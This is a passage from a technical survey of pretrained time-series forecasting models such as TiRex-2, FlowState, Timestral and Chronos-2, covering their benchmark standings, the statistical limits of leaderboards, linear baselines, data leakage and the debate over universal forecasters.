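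Auer, Podest and colleagues (2025) introduced TiRex, a recurrent forecaster that runs an xLSTM over patches of a single series. Its successor, *TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026), adds attention across series. It uses 38.4 million active parameters for one series and 44.1 million more for several. Each new patch takes the same computation however long the history is, and accuracy held steady on a synthetic stream of 32 million steps.

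Attention across series seems to add about 3 points to TiRex-2's skill score on the benchmark fev-bench. The skill score is the percentage by which a model's error is below that of repeating the last season. TiRex-2 scores 45.5, and the original TiRex, which has no link between series, scores 42.6. Removing the attention across series from TiRex-2 lowered its score to 35.8, but that version probably trained badly, since it scored below the original TiRex.

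FlowState (Graf, Ortner and colleagues, 2025) is a state-space model with 3 to 18.6 million parameters that reads single time steps instead of patches. It multiplies the step size Δ by 24 divided by the season length in time steps, so 15-minute data with a daily season of 96 steps gets a factor of 0.25. A day then spans the same length of model time at any sampling rate, so one set of weights can handle different rates. The model outputs coefficients for polynomials over continuous time and evaluates those polynomials at whatever interval the forecast needs.

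FlowState's ablations use a relative error, explained below. They start from 0.725 for a small version:

| Change to FlowState | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.725 |
| Step size also depends on the input, as in Mamba | 0.749 |
| Fixed linear decoder | 0.754 |
| No adjustment for season length | 0.799 |
| Real instead of complex numbers in A | 0.862 |

With real numbers, each part of the state can only fade, not rotate, so it can't follow a cycle by itself. The adjustment for season length also helps a lot, but it gives FlowState information that most other models must infer. Mamba's input-dependent step size made forecasts worse, although Graf and colleagues suspect that it conflicted with their season-length adjustment. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) pretrained a Mamba forecaster in *A Mamba Foundation Model for Time Series Forecasting*. They started from a Mamba language model, added a second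 encoder that reads the window backwards, and reported accuracy comparable to that of the pretrained forecasters of the time.

### The standings in late 2026

GIFT-Eval, published by Salesforce in 2024, is the benchmark with the most entries. *t0* (2026) describes it as 97 tasks from seven domains, with data recorded at intervals from one second to one year. On each task, the model's mean absolute scaled error is divided by that of a naive forecast that repeats the last season. The usual overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios, so a score of 0.70 means the model's error is typically 30 per cent lower than the naive forecast's.

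The table gives this relative error on GIFT-Eval and two newer benchmarks, TIME and fev-bench. Petralia and colleagues collected the scores on 15 October 2026, except FlowState's, which comes from its own paper. Timestral is their own family of patch transformers, released by the French company Mistral.

| | Family | Parameters | GIFT-Eval | TIME | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral, largest | Transformer | 209 million | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.605 |
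| TimesFM-3 | Transformer | 330 million | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.622 |
| TiRex-2 | Recurrent | 82 million | 0.697 | – | 0.663 |
| Chronos-2 | Transformer | 120 million | 0.698 | 0.662 | 0.645 |
| FlowState, largest | State-space | 19 million | 0.701 | – | – |
| Timestral, smallest | Transformer | 5 million | 0.705 | 0.652 | 0.655 |
| Moirai 2.0 | Transformer | – | 0.728 | 0.703 | 0.728 |

A transformer, a recurrent model and a state-space model score within 1 per cent of each other on GIFT-Eval, from 0.697 to 0.701. Scores among the transformers vary more, from 0.658 to 0.728. The leaders are also the newest models, so their advantage may come from better synthetic data and training methods. Mistral pretrained Timestral entirely on synthetic series and added real ones only in a shorter second stage.

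The comparison between TiRex-2 and Chronos-2 is the closest to a controlled one. Podest and colleagues trained a version of TiRex-2 on a collection matched to Chronos-2's, and it outperformed Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval. The leaderboard's second TiRex-2 entry, probably this version, scores 0.678. On fev-bench, which has more covariates, Chronos-2 has the lower average error, though each model wins about half of the tasks.

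None of these models was in the top ten on GIFT-Eval on 7 September 2026. All ten places belonged to agentic pipelines, which select or combine several forecasters for each series. Nine of the ten had no code for reproducing their results. Their rankings are weak evidence about which model family is best, because a pipeline can use several.

Sikder and Pillutla also calculated how small a difference the leaderboard can detect. Its 97 tasks come from only 28 datasets, and the same models tend to do well on tasks from the same dataset. A standard test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in average rank of about 6.8 places, but neighbours in the top ten are typically 0.91 apart. Detecting a difference that small would take about 48 times as many datasets. For the relative error in the table, the detectable difference is about 5 per cent. Timestral's lead over TimesFM-3 is well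 below that, and its leads over Chronos-2 and FlowState are slightly above it.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Only two other entries, both pipelines, are statistically tied with the leader by average rank, but 16 are by relative error, including TimesFM-3. Average ranks can also change when new entries are added, even if no existing entry is rerun. In the week to 7 September, three unrelated submissions reversed the order of three entries already in the top ten.

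### Linear baselines and language models

Early pretrained forecasters did not clearly beat models trained on each dataset. In GIFT-Eval's first results, Salesforce ranked PatchTST above Moirai Large. In 2025, *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* reported that a carefully tuned linear regression beat both iTransformer and Chronos Base, an early version of Chronos, on GIFT-Eval. The paper proposed using stronger baselines and more nonlinear datasets.

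*Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Zero-Shot Forecasting?*, also from 2025, used an even simpler design. It extracts features with principal component analysis, which summarises a window by a few weighted sums, and forecasts from them with a linear layer trained on each dataset. This model was competitive with the best pretrained models of the time. Because it needs training data from the target dataset, the result casts doubt on the value of zero-shot forecasting only where such data exist.

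Newer models have probably overtaken the regression that beat Chronos Base. On TIME, Chronos-2's error is 10 per cent below that of Chronos-Bolt, the successor to Chronos Base, and Timestral's is 15 per cent below. This evidence is indirect because the comparisons published with TimesFM-3, TiRex-2 and Timestral don't include a linear regression tuned with the same care. Such regressions have come close to neural models throughout this field.

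Other methods reuse language models. Some put the numbers into a text prompt, while GPT4TS and Time-LLM convert patches into inputs for a language model whose weights stay mostly fixed. In 2024, Mingtian Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three such forecasters, or replaced it with a single attention layer or transformer block. Accuracy usually stayed the same or improved, with much less computation. This undermines the claim that knowledge of language helps forecast numbers. TimesFM-3, Chronos-2 and Timestral were trained on time series, so the result doesn't apply to them.

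### Is a universal forecaster a category error?

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that pretraining one model on time series from many domains is a category error, because those series share only a format. A vision model can transfer what it learns because an edge in a photograph obeys the same optics whether it outlines a cat or a car. A spike in a share price, however, has no causal connection with one in a heart recording. They say a model trained on both can keep only what all domains have in common, and may end up as an expensive smoothing filter.

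They add that a model can't identify the domain of a series from its numbers alone. In their example, the window 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could be a share price drifting upwards, which would keep rising, or a controlled system approaching a target of 10, which would level off.

The example doesn't quite work. If a system closes a fixed fraction of its distance to 10 at each step and goes from 1 to 2, its next values are 2.89, 3.68 and 4.38. The steps shrink, so five exact values are enough to distinguish the two cases. With noise, the values could be ambiguous, but then averaging the two forecasts is the best response to the available information, and a probabilistic model can express the uncertainty as a wider range.

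Dai and colleagues also argue formally that no structure common to all time series rules any sequence out, because some linear system can generate any given sequence. But forecasting only requires some continuations to be more likely than others. In Graf and colleagues' comparison, Chronos-2-Synth, a version of Chronos-2 trained only on synthetic data, has a relative error of 0.720 on GIFT-Eval, against 0.698 for the full model. Trends, cycles and noise learned from synthetic series evidently carry over to many real domains. Dai and colleagues partly attribute the success of pretrained models to memorisation of the test series, but Chronos-2-Synth can't have memorised them.

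Their point about outside events is stronger. No model given only past values can predict a market crash or a change of policy. But a small model trained on one domain has the same limitation, so this is a reason to add covariates, not to avoid pretraining across domains. TimesFM-3 accepts covariates with known future values, such as planned promotions, but these don't help it predict unexpected events.

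The disagreement is narrower than the title suggests. Dai and colleagues accept that pretrained models are useful when a new series has little history, and they support large models for related domains such as electricity and traffic. Where data arrive continuously, they expect a light model trained on that series to do better. They propose measuring time to recovery, the number of steps after a sudden change until the error returns to its earlier average. As defined, the measure is too easy to satisfy because a single lucky forecast ends the count. If errors are independent and normally distributed, a model whose errors had permanently doubled would "recover" in about three steps on average.

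### Familiar test data and long horizons

Many benchmark datasets are public and old, so pretrained models may have been trained on them. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a survey of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained forecasters, which found that only about 6 per cent of the datasets had never appeared in any of the models' training collections. It also reports that an overlap of 0.1 per cent can change the mean absolute percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points. *Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) traced the data behind 15 models and found no leakage within any single study, but growing confusion about which data are for training and which are for testing.

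Entrants to GIFT-Eval are asked to declare leakage. They declared it for 17 of the 130 registered entries, none of which is in the top ten. Chronos-2 and TTM-r3 were also trained on the earlier part of some datasets whose later part is in the test. This doesn't leak test values, but it isn't fully zero-shot either. TiRex-2 scores 0.697 with overlapping datasets removed and 0.678 in its other entry, a gap of 3 per cent, which is larger than most gaps between adjacent entries on the leaderboard.

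The standings are least informative about long horizons because the headline scores average over short, medium and long ones. When Sikder and Pillutla examined each group separately, they could not distinguish any neighbouring pair in the top ten. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested seven pretrained models on altered versions of GIFT-Eval series, such as series with a steeper trend. TimesFM-3 was the most accurate for at least five of eight kinds of structure at every horizon length. TiRex-2 was tested only on short horizons because its output length is limited.

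Other long-horizon tests favour the smaller recurrent and state-space models, but under special conditions. Podest and colleagues found that TiRex-2 beat Chronos-2 on chaotic systems at every horizon from 32 to 1,056 steps, by a margin that grew with the horizon. But both models received the future values of the system's other variables, so the test measures how well they use covariates more than how far ahead they can forecast. In 480-step forecasts of ETTm1, FlowState beat TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2-Synth at most sampling intervals. Its margin was largest at unusual intervals, which were probably rare in its competitors' training data.
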